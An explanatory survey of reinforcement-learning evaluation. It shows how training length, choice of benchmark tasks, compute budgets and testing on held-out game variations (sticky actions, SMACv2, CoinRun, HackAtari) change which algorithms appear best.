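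### The winner at 100,000 steps and the winner at 500,000

Training length alone can reverse a ranking. In the SimPLe paper, PPO has a higher average score than Rainbow on 18 of the 26 games after 100,000 steps, but Rainbow leads on 22 after 500,000. The settings were the same at both lengths. Rainbow's had been chosen for long runs, so it might also have led at 100,000 steps if it had been tuned for that length. SimPLe's own advantage over PPO disappeared by 500,000 steps.

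Experiments have no single standard training length. Castro lists Atari experiments of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames, and suspects that computing costs and arbitrary choice explain most of the variety. Ceron and colleagues found that rankings can be highly sensitive to training length. One check is to keep training past the official budget. The developers of BBF, an agent built for Atari 100k, did this to make sure it could keep improving.

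Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that a whole line of work on Atari 100k chose its baselines badly for this reason. Researchers looked for the best algorithms at 200 million frames and assumed that they would also be the ones to beat at 100,000 steps. The leaders at 200 million frames were *distributional* algorithms, which predict the whole range of returns that might follow an action instead of only the average. C51, QR-DQN and IQN are of this kind, and Rainbow includes C51. Korkmaz trained these three and four simpler algorithms at both lengths. At 100,000 steps, the human-normalised scores were:

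| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network, a design from 2015, has a median score more than twice that of any other algorithm in the table. Its score is only 11% below the published result for DrQ, which adds shifted copies of the screen to a dueling network, and 15% above the result Agarwal and colleagues got when they re-ran DrQ. DrQ's developers reported a gain of 82% over DER but did not compare DrQ with the plain dueling network. That omission is hard to defend because it leaves unclear how much the shifted copies contribute.

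The reversal is less clear-cut than Korkmaz suggests. Double Q-learning and C51 both have higher mean scores than the dueling network. All three distributional algorithms also beat plain DQN on every measure, so predicting a distribution of returns is not simply a handicap when data are limited. For fairness, Korkmaz gave every algorithm the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, but this did not ensure equal tuning. DrQ's developers chose those settings for an agent built on a dueling network, and they may suit the dueling network better than they suit IQN.

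### Why a smaller model can win early

Korkmaz also proves a theorem about how such reversals can arise. It concerns *regret*, the total reward an agent loses over its training compared with the best possible policy. Building on a result by Zanette and colleagues from 2020, it uses a formula that, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, is

$$\text{regret} \approx d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$$

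Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $d$ is the number of features the model uses to describe a situation, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the error that remains because those features can't represent the true values exactly. The first term is the loss from learning, which is higher for a model with more features but grows slowly. The second is the loss from using a slightly wrong model, which the agent incurs in every episode.

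Take a small model with 25 features and an error of 0.02, and a large one with 100 features and an error of 0.001. Dividing the regret by $K$ gives the average loss per episode:

| | After 10,000 episodes | After 4 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Large model | 1.01 | 0.06 |

The small model is well ahead at first because it has less to learn. The large model overtakes it at around 700,000 episodes. Korkmaz's theorem states that, for suitable pairs of small and large models, the small one has the advantage below some amount of training and the large one has it above some higher amount.

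The theorem applies to *linear* function approximation, in which the features are fixed in advance and the agent learns only how to weight them. DQN, C51 and the dueling network learn their own features, so the formula doesn't cover them, and nobody can determine $d$ or $\mathcal{I}$ for an Atari agent. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that each class of problems contains at least one on which every algorithm does badly, but that problem may be nothing like an Atari game. The theorem therefore shows that rankings can reverse with more data, not that they usually will. It doesn't imply Korkmaz's stronger claim that performance in long training carries no relevant information about performance in short training.

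### Counting steps or counting hours

A training budget can also be set in hours. Steps are the natural unit when experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot. In a fast simulator, steps take almost no time, and a researcher mainly wants to know how soon a usable policy will be ready.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared how quickly PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 learn, measured in both training steps and hours. They trained each algorithm with six seeds on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached good scores in fewer steps, but PPO often reached them in fewer hours. On finger-spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, PPO clearly needed more steps than the other two but less time.

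PPO was fast because it collected experience from 2,048 copies of the simulator at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one, which is how researchers commonly run them. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge this and point to recent work on running SAC in parallel. Their result is useful to someone choosing between standard packages today, but it can't show that PPO would be faster if all three had the same number of simulators. The chart for steps shows the average of the six runs, while the one for hours highlights the best run.

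### Randomising the simulator's physics

The same researchers tested one possible reason for PPO's popularity in robotics, which is that the other algorithms may cope badly with *domain randomisation*. This technique varies the simulated physics during training so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values that the real robot won't match. Engineers who train robots in simulation often use it, usually with PPO.

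Hamed and colleagues trained all three algorithms with no randomisation and at four increasing levels of it. They randomised body mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. At the lowest level, mass ranged from 85% to 115% of its normal value, and at the highest from 50% to 180%. They then tested policy transfer by running each trained agent in 15 simulators with physics close to normal and in 15 others with larger changes.

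None of the three algorithms had a consistent advantage. Randomisation helped SAC a great deal on two walking-robot tasks, walker-walk and walker-stand. On finger-spin, all three did well with the narrowest randomisation range. On other tasks, wide ranges lowered the scores of several algorithms. These results count against the idea that SAC and TD-MPC2 are unsuited to randomised training, but only for transfer between versions of the same simulator.

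More randomisation was not reliably better. The two widest training ranges included all the physics values in the harder tests, yet they didn't consistently beat the narrower ones. On finger-spin, agents trained on the narrowest range did well in the harder tests, even though all of those simulators were outside that range. A wide range prepares the agent for more conditions but gives it less practice in each, and makes the task harder to learn.

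These transfer results come from the best of the six runs for each algorithm and level of randomisation. They show what an engineer might get by training six agents and keeping the strongest, which is a reasonable way to prepare a robot, but not how well a typical run would transfer. Picking the best run also helps an algorithm with erratic results more than a steady one.

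## How the choice of tasks changes which algorithm wins

A comparison shows only which algorithm is better on the tasks tested, even if the algorithms were tuned fairly and run many times. Readers usually want to know whether the ranking transfers to other tasks. SimPLe and DER each outscored the other on 13 Atari games, so a test on half a dozen games could have made either one look clearly better, depending on which games were chosen.

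### DQN and Rainbow on different sets of games

Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, with five seeds per game, and found that their ranking by interquartile mean changed dramatically depending on the games. This happened even though Rainbow's published median over the full benchmark is almost three times DQN's. A handful of subsets is enough to show that the order can reverse, but not how often an ordinary choice of games would reverse it.

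*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight agents separately on each of 57 games, using scores from the Agent57 paper. It then found the consensus ranking, the one that disagrees least, on average, with the 57 separate rankings. On 15 of the games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents were in a different order from the consensus. A random ranking would disagree on 14 pairs on average, so the rankings on some of these games give little information about the overall order.

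However, the "agents" include a human and a program that plays at random. Thirteen of the 28 pairs involve at least one of them, so part of the disagreement may reflect how hard a game is for people rather than which algorithm is better.

The same scores on the same games can also produce quite different rankings, depending on how they are combined. Lanctot and colleagues simulated an evaluator who samples scores and updates a ranking after each sample. Ranking the agents by average score, with each game rescaled to run from 0 to 100, put about 26% of the pairs of agents in a different order from the consensus ranking. The best method based on wins and losses differed on less than 1%. This comparison favours methods based on wins and losses, because the consensus is built from rankings and ignores the size of a lead.

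### Predicting 57 games from five

Few teams have the computing power to test an algorithm on all 57 Atari games. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) reports that only one of the 17 algorithms with complete results on the website Papers with Code came from outside Google or DeepMind. Other teams test on a subset of the games, which varies from paper to paper.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for a small set of games that would predict the full-suite median. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 games. Human-normalised scores differ so much between games that they first put them on a logarithmic scale:

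$$\phi(x) = \log_{10}(1 + \max(0, x))$$

Here $x$ is the score in per cent. On this scale, going from 100% to 1,000% counts about as much as going from 10% to 100%. They then tried every possible set of five games, about four million in all. For each set, they fitted a weighted sum of the five transformed scores to the transformed median, and tested it on algorithms they had left out of the fitting. The search took about an hour.

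The set of five games that best predicted the median score on the full benchmark was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Its estimates are typically within about 10% of the true median and take less than a tenth of the computation. The seven games in the first DQN paper give an error of 39%, worse than the 27% from Name This Game alone. One of the seven, Pong, is nearly useless for prediction because most algorithms reach its maximum score.

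Five games can do this well because many Atari games measure much the same thing. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with very similar rules, had the most closely correlated scores of any pair.

To test the method on new results, Aitchison and colleagues applied it to a later paper comparing a new algorithm, C2D, with three older ones. The table lists those results below those of five well-known algorithms. MuZero plans ahead using a learned model, and Ape-X collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

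| Scores from | Algorithm | True median | Atari-5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers | MuZero | 2,041% | 2,091% |
| | Agent57 | 1,975% | 1,817% |
| | Ape-X | 434% | 475% |
| | IQN | 237% | 215% |
| | Rainbow | 227% | 225% |
| C2D paper | Rainbow | 147% | 118% |
| | C2D | 133% | 111% |
| | IQN | 129% | 95% |
| | C51 | 109% | 96% |

In the C2D paper, the average error was 18.9%, nearly twice the expected figure. All four estimates were too low by a similar proportion, and Aitchison and colleagues suspect that different game settings were the cause. C51 and IQN swapped places in the ranking, but C2D still ranked above both and below Rainbow, so the paper's conclusion would have been the same.

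IQN and Rainbow also swap places in the upper half of the table, since IQN has a slightly higher true median but a slightly lower estimate. The 62 algorithms range from barely better than random play to 20 times the human level, and Atari-5 easily separates the weak from the strong. But a typical new paper claims a gain of 5% or 10% over its closest rival, and an estimate with a 10% error is too imprecise to confirm a gain that small. The error on new algorithms is probably somewhat higher than 10%, because the search kept the best of four million sets.

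A predictor fitted to past algorithms also depends on future ones having similar strengths. Atari-5 predicts scores poorly on hard-exploration games, where most of the 62 algorithms did no better than random play and so provided little useful data for fitting. In Skiing, the entire score comes at the end, and results were negatively correlated with those on Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid. If a new algorithm matched Rainbow on every game except Montezuma's Revenge, which it solved, its Atari-5 score would be identical to Rainbow's and the full median would barely change. Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers who care about exploration to report the hard-exploration games individually.

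### The same hopping robot in two suites

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared two tasks that, unlike Atari games, look almost the same. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. OpenAI's Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite both include a version that runs on the MuJoCo simulator. They argue that an algorithm that does well on one version should do well on the other.

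SAC, MBPO and ALM were each trained with 30 seeds for 500,000 steps. SAC learns directly from experience. MBPO and ALM are *model-based*, meaning they also learn to predict what the robot's actions will do. On Gym's Hopper, all three learned to hop, and the two model-based algorithms did as well as SAC or better. On the Control Suite's version, SAC did poorly but got some reward, while MBPO and ALM got none. Researchers who tested on only one of these benchmarks could have recommended the model-based methods or dismissed them, depending on which benchmark they chose.

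The two versions differ in three ways:

| | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Four parts, three joints | One more torso part and one more joint |
| Reward | Bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small cost for effort | Between 0 and 1 at each step |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode runs on to 1,000 steps |

The last difference, that Gym ends an episode when the agent falls, seems the most likely explanation. A Gym agent that falls starts again on its foot, so it spends most of its training near a position from which it can hop. A Control Suite agent that falls early can spend the rest of the episode on the floor earning nothing. To test this explanation, Voelcker and colleagues also trained the three algorithms on Gym's Hopper with early endings switched off. MBPO got much worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before.

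So ending episodes early affects MBPO a great deal, but it can't by itself explain why ALM fails on the Control Suite. The cause could be the reward, the extra joint, or some combination of the differences, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The reward seems more likely, since Gym rewards the robot just for staying upright, which gives an untrained agent something to learn from. TD-MPC2 is also model-based and does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so the problem isn't common to all model-based algorithms.

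Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, which receives no task reward and tries to learn a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In the original paper, which used Gym's Hopper, it learned various hops and other movements that researchers could reuse for later tasks. On the Control Suite's Hopper, it learned 20 "skills", and in the examples that Voelcker and colleagues show, the robot moves straight into a fixed pose and stays there. Such poses are easy to tell apart, and they blame the lack of early endings, which leaves the robot free to lie down. The explanation is convincing, though the robot's body and the reward also differ between the two versions.

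All four algorithms first appeared in papers that used Gym, so their designers had good reason to make choices that worked well on it. Some of those choices may have depended on Gym's rule for what happens when a simulated robot falls over, which nobody thought of as part of the algorithm.

### How often a small benchmark names a different winner

Hopper is only one task, which Voelcker and colleagues chose to make a point. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the choice of tasks changes which algorithm wins. They studied learning from fixed datasets, through both offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning. They tuned ten algorithms on 57 continuous control datasets and also tuned five of the ten on Atari datasets.

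ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, ranked first on all 57 continuous control datasets taken together. Omi and colleagues then drew thousands of smaller benchmarks at random from these datasets and checked which algorithm won each one. They counted a change of winner only if another algorithm came first on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

| Datasets in the benchmark | Share with a different winner |
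|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

The original paper on Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, used 12 continuous control datasets. A researcher who picked 12 datasets at random would therefore name a different winner almost a quarter of the time. A researcher who wanted a particular algorithm to win could search for a benchmark that favoured it. Omi and colleagues searched the random benchmarks and found a 10-dataset benchmark that Decision Transformer won by a clear margin, and a 12-dataset benchmark that an older algorithm called BCQ won.

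The strongest algorithms had similar overall scores, so some of the reversals in ranking are between algorithms that perform about equally well and would make little difference to a user. But each small benchmark is part of the full suite it is compared with, so the two agree more than two separate suites would.

Algorithm rankings agreed less between task groups that differed in kind than between random groups. Omi and colleagues grouped the 57 datasets by the source of the recorded behaviour, such as human operators, scripted controllers or trained agents. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between these groups, $\tau$ averaged about 0.17, so roughly 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. Between random groups of the same sizes, it averaged 0.26,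 or 63%.

The offline algorithm CQL came last of five on continuous control but third on Atari. BCQ led on a set of maze tasks but did badly on Atari. Omi and colleagues also ran CQL's original code to check whether their own version was at fault, and got similar scores on continuous control. These results cover only learning from recorded data. Agents that collect their own data might transfer better or worse, but nobody has yet run an equally large test on them.

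### A learning rule discovered on Atari

The best evidence that success on one benchmark can carry over to others comes from an algorithm that a computer designed. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describe a system that learns its own learning rule. In DQN, people wrote down the formula for the training targets. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network produces the targets. It works like this:

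1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule.
2. A large population of agents trains with this rule, each agent in its own environment.
3. The system estimates how changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjusts the meta-network to improve it.
4. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

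The agents also make predictions with no preset meaning, which the rule puts to use. Some turned out to anticipate large rewards.

The researchers discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on a wider set of environments:

| Rule | Discovered on | Tested on, without further changes to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | Atari | Procgen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
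| Disco103 | Atari, Procgen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on a number of these benchmarks, including some whose observations and actions are very different from Atari's. The rules also worked for agents with much larger networks than those used during discovery.

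Procgen is a harder test for Disco57 than most algorithms face. Its best version took about 600 million steps on each Atari game, or some 34 billion in total, all aimed at raising scores in those games. The rule could easily have come to depend on quirks of Atari that don't exist elsewhere. If it had depended only on those quirks, it would have failed on Procgen.

Oh and colleagues found that the rule improved as they increased the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and the total amount of experience. Disco103 had more of all of these than Disco57, so comparing them can't show which mattered most. Disco103 was also trained on Procgen and DMLab-30, so those two benchmarks no longer count as unseen for it. Every benchmark in the study is a game or a simulated world, so the result is evidence of transfer between games, but not direct evidence about robots.

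Oh and colleagues released Disco103, and others have since tried it in conditions far from the original ones. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it as a reference in a small study of another learned rule. The agents had small networks and read a few numbers instead of images. In the Atari games, these were the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Each figure is the average final score of five agents after 4 million steps, plus or minus the standard deviation:

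| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| LunarLander | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Q\*bert | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

DQN, which is at least ten years older than Disco103, wins four of the six tasks, and Disco103's lead on Seaquest is well within the spread between runs. The four Atari games were in Disco103's training set, so unfamiliar games can't explain its weak results there. The inputs, networks and length of training all differed from the original set-up, and the 4 million training steps were far fewer than the 50 million in a standard Atari run. The test is rough because it used five agents per task and a single learning rate for Disco103, but it suggests that a rule's advantage can depend on the kind of agent as well as the kind of task.

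*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, on tasks where two or more agents learn to cooperate, a type of problem new to Disco103. On a navigation task, MAPPO led after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 led after 1 million. In Overcooked, a cooking game, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, MAPPO scored 3.0 and Disco103 scored 10.0. The choice of partner can therefore decide which algorithm looks good, even on the same task.

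### Tuning on some games and reporting on others

Repeating a comparison with new random seeds guards against settings that scored well by luck, but not against settings that work better because of something peculiar to the chosen games. If a team tries 50 ideas on ten games and keeps the best, the gain may persist through any number of new runs on those ten games but disappear on an eleventh.

The remedy is to tune on one set of games and report results on another. Atari researchers did this before the deep learning era. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, for example, used a training set of five games in 2012. According to Castro, the practice has become less common, and papers now tend to use a single set of games for both. Castro recommends comparing algorithms only on games that weren't used for tuning, and analysing the results game by game.

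Two pressures probably explain much of the decline. Published averages cover all 57 Atari games, or the 26 in Atari 100k, so a team that set some aside for tuning could no longer compare its average with them. Runs are also expensive, and a team that can afford only five games will be reluctant to use some of them for results that won't appear in the paper.

Keeping test games strictly separate from the games used for tuning is also harder than it was in 2012. A new algorithm usually builds on an old one such as Rainbow, whose parts researchers kept because they raised scores on the same 57 games. Even if a team never uses a game during its own project, its algorithm can still reflect years of other people's tuning on that game.

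Aitchison and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to keep tuning and test games separate. Alongside Atari-5, they proposed three other games for development and tuning (Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge), which predict the median score across the full Atari benchmark with an error of about 17%. They chose both sets to track the same median, so an improvement on the tuning games will probably show up on the test games. For the same reason, success on the test games is weak evidence about tasks unlike Atari. Holding back whole benchmarks, as Oh and colleagues did, tests performance on unfamiliar kinds of tasks more directly.

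## Testing agents on the game they were trained on

Researchers can hold back some games to check whether they have over-tuned an algorithm to the others, but they less often test a trained agent on something held back from its training. In the usual Atari protocol, an agent's published score comes from the same game it trained on. In supervised learning, this would count as testing on the training data. A high score shows that the agent can earn points in that exact game, but its method may be very different from what a person watching it would assume.

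### Playing from memory

Because the Atari emulator is deterministic, an agent that finds a good sequence of moves can repeat it and get the same score every time without using the screen. Engineers call such a policy *open-loop* because its actions depend only on the time step, while a *closed-loop* policy responds to what it observes.

Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to show how well an agent can play by memorising. The Brute stores everything it has tried as a tree, with a new branch wherever it made a different move. Because the game is deterministic, it can learn a branch's exact score by playing it once. In each new game, it follows the best branch so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better branch. It treats every history as a separate situation, so nothing it learns about one screen helps with a similar one. In an earlier comparison under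 different test rules, the Brute beat the best learning algorithm of its time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At every frame, the software may ignore the agent's choice $a$ and repeat the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

An agent that responds to the screen is barely affected, because its new action starts a third of a frame late on average. With the usual frame skip of four, there is only a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) that the action never takes effect. But a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. If it contains 100 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is less than one in a trillion.

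Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. These are the average scores over the last 100 games of training:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
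| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN scored about the same as before. DQN trained from scratch under each rule, so the results show that it doesn't need determinism to learn, but not whether a DQN agent trained in a deterministic game relies on memorised moves.

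Castro and colleagues ran a similar check on DQN and Rainbow. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

Researchers had tried other ways to add randomness. Some started each game from a random point in a recording of human play, but the game was still deterministic after that. Others replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, which is harsh in a game like Q\*bert, where one wrong jump can throw the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent will probably be safe if it stops pressing the joystick before it reaches the edge. OpenAI's Gym varied how many frames each action lasted, but the action always began immediately, so the agent kept its perfect reaction time.

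Sticky actions prevent exact replay but not every kind of memorising. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which agents memorised particular mazes, and neither sticky actions nor random starting points reliably prevented this. This makes sense because occasionally repeating an action doesn't change a maze's layout.

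### StarCraft battles won by the clock

StarCraft II benchmarks have had the same weakness. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests only combat between small armies, without the game's economy. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only that unit's surroundings, and the team fights the game's built-in AI. AlphaStar, by contrast, played the full game with one central controller. SMAC became perhaps the most popular benchmark for teams of cooperating agents, and by 2022 the best algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most of its 14 maps.

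In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, on these maps but gave each policy only its unit's identity and the current time step. Only the training procedure used the full state of the battle, as is normal on SMAC.

On four maps, MAPPO's open-loop policies won as often as policies that could see the battle. On one of these maps, two stalkers and three zealots fight an identical team. On another map, where 27 marines face 30, the open-loop policies did much worse than policies that could see the battle, but still won often. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good open-loop policy on ten of the 14 maps. The four exceptions include "corridor", where six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings.

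SMAC begins every battle on a map with the same units in the same places, so one good plan can work repeatedly. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this in a second way, by using the time step alone to predict the values that a trained QMIX agent assigned to situations in a battle. For most of a battle, the error was only 5–10% of the average value.

These experiments show that an agent can win many SMAC maps without using observations, but not that the published agents did so. Those agents had full observations and may have used them, but a high win rate on these maps isn't evidence that they did.

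SMACv2 picks each team's units at random for every battle. It also randomises where they start, either with the two armies facing each other or with the agents' team surrounded, and gives most units their real sight and attack ranges, which SMAC had made the same for all units. With these changes, the open-loop version of MAPPO failed on every map. The normal versions of MAPPO and QMIX still won often on some maps, but rarely when the enemy had extra units, as in battles of 20 against 23.

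An optional harder version hides each enemy from every unit except the first one to see it. Units then have to coordinate without all seeing the same targets, and both algorithms struggled to win.

### Game modes and held-out levels

We can test what an agent has learned more directly by letting it play a version of the game it has never seen. Many Atari cartridges included such versions, which players chose with switches on the console. In 2018, Machado and colleagues made them available in ALE, which has 414 versions of 48 games.

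Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default version of four games and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained new DQN agents on those other versions from scratch. All agents trained for 50 million frames, and each figure is an average over five runs:

| Version | Agent trained on the default game | Agent trained on this version |
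|---|---|---|
| Freeway, vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, the same with a harsher collision rule | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 179.0 | 518.0 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

In every version of Freeway, a chicken can cross a busy road by going up while avoiding the cars, but DQN evidently learned something narrower. Farebrother and colleagues found that two standard remedies from supervised learning, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and a penalty on large weights, helped DQN learn features that were more useful on other versions.

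Atari games have fewer than ten versions each on average, too few to show how much variety an agent needs. Cobbe and colleagues therefore wrote CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates as many levels as a researcher wants. The character starts on the left, and the agent earns its only reward by reaching a coin on the far right without hitting an obstacle. They trained PPO on sets of levels of different sizes, for 256 million steps each, and tested it on new levels from the same generator. They used two networks, the one from DQN and a deeper one from an algorithm called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five seeds:

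| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| A new one each time | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but only two-thirds of the new ones. With DQN's network, a gap between performance on training levels and new levels was still visible at 16,000 training levels, far more than earlier studies of transfer had used. In a maze game, the deeper network with memory needed more than 64,000 training mazes to close the gap completely.

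The row for 500 levels matters most for comparing methods. The two networks differ by about one percentage point on the training levels, but the deeper one leads by ten points on new levels. A researcher who tested only on the training levels would have missed most of its advantage.

Using 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing the gap. Penalising large weights, dropout, covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles, and normalising the signals inside the network all helped. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. This seems at odds with Zhang and colleagues' results on mazes, but the benefit of randomness probably depends on the game, as Cobbe and colleagues expected.

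New levels from the same generator are still a fairly easy test. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on fixed levels of arcade games memorised action sequences, and that generated levels could prevent this. But agents could then overfit to the kind of level the generator makes. The same limit applies to SMACv2, which picks units for training and test battles with the same probabilities.

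### HackAtari

An agent that fails on a new version of a game may fail because the version is harder. All the Freeway versions with more and faster traffic have this problem. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier or changing details that shouldn't matter. Their software, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of at least 33 games.

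The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while the game runs. The main example is Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can return the ball by following the opponent's paddle, and earlier work by some of the HackAtari researchers found that trained agents do this. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent had failed to reveal it, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were playing as intended.

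To test for this, HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, while the ball is moving towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The ball's behaviour and the agent's task are unchanged. DQN's average result fell from a 19-point win to a 15-point loss.

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from pixels on 17 games with 32 variations. Besides DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA, they included MDQN and i-DQN, two later descendants of DQN. All the agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames and with sticky actions. The researchers measured the change in performance relative to random play:

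$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each measured in both the new and old versions of the game. A value of −100% means the agent is no better than random in the new version. DQN's change in Pong is −86%.

The next table counts the games on which each algorithm lost more than half of its lead over random play. It uses one variation per game and leaves out Bowling, where random play outscored most of the agents even in the original game.

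| Algorithm | Games with a loss of more than half |
|---|---|
| DQN | 15 of 16 |
| PPO | 14 of 16 |
| MDQN | 14 of 16 |
| i-DQN | 13 of 16 |
| C51 | 9 of 11 |
| IMPALA | 10 of 16 |

IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once, held up best among these six, and on average it still scored above a human expert in the variations. In the original Pong, it had one of the lowest scores (9, against 18 to 20 for four of the others), but it was the only one that still beat the lazy opponent.

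It isn't clear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and its smoother updates may have helped. Its deeper network may also have helped, since the same network did better on CoinRun. The paper is inconsistent about whether PPO used the same kind of network, so comparing the two can't show whether the network made the difference.

SCoBots, agents that work with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of pixels, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Other agents that use objects were also hardly affected by colour changes. In Pong, two versions of PPO that saw only simplified images of the objects still beat the lazy opponent by 12 points. But most changes to how a game works lowered these agents' scores too, so reading objects correctly isn't enough to prevent a drop.

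### The same changes tried on people

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and kept the data of 128 (134 in one passage of the paper) who had completed the study properly. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation of it for 15 minutes. The participants were volunteers rather than professional players, and could earn a bonus for high scores.

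People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which got a new maze. These two variations are therefore doubtful as simplifications. A few of the results, with the score in the original game first:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
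| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
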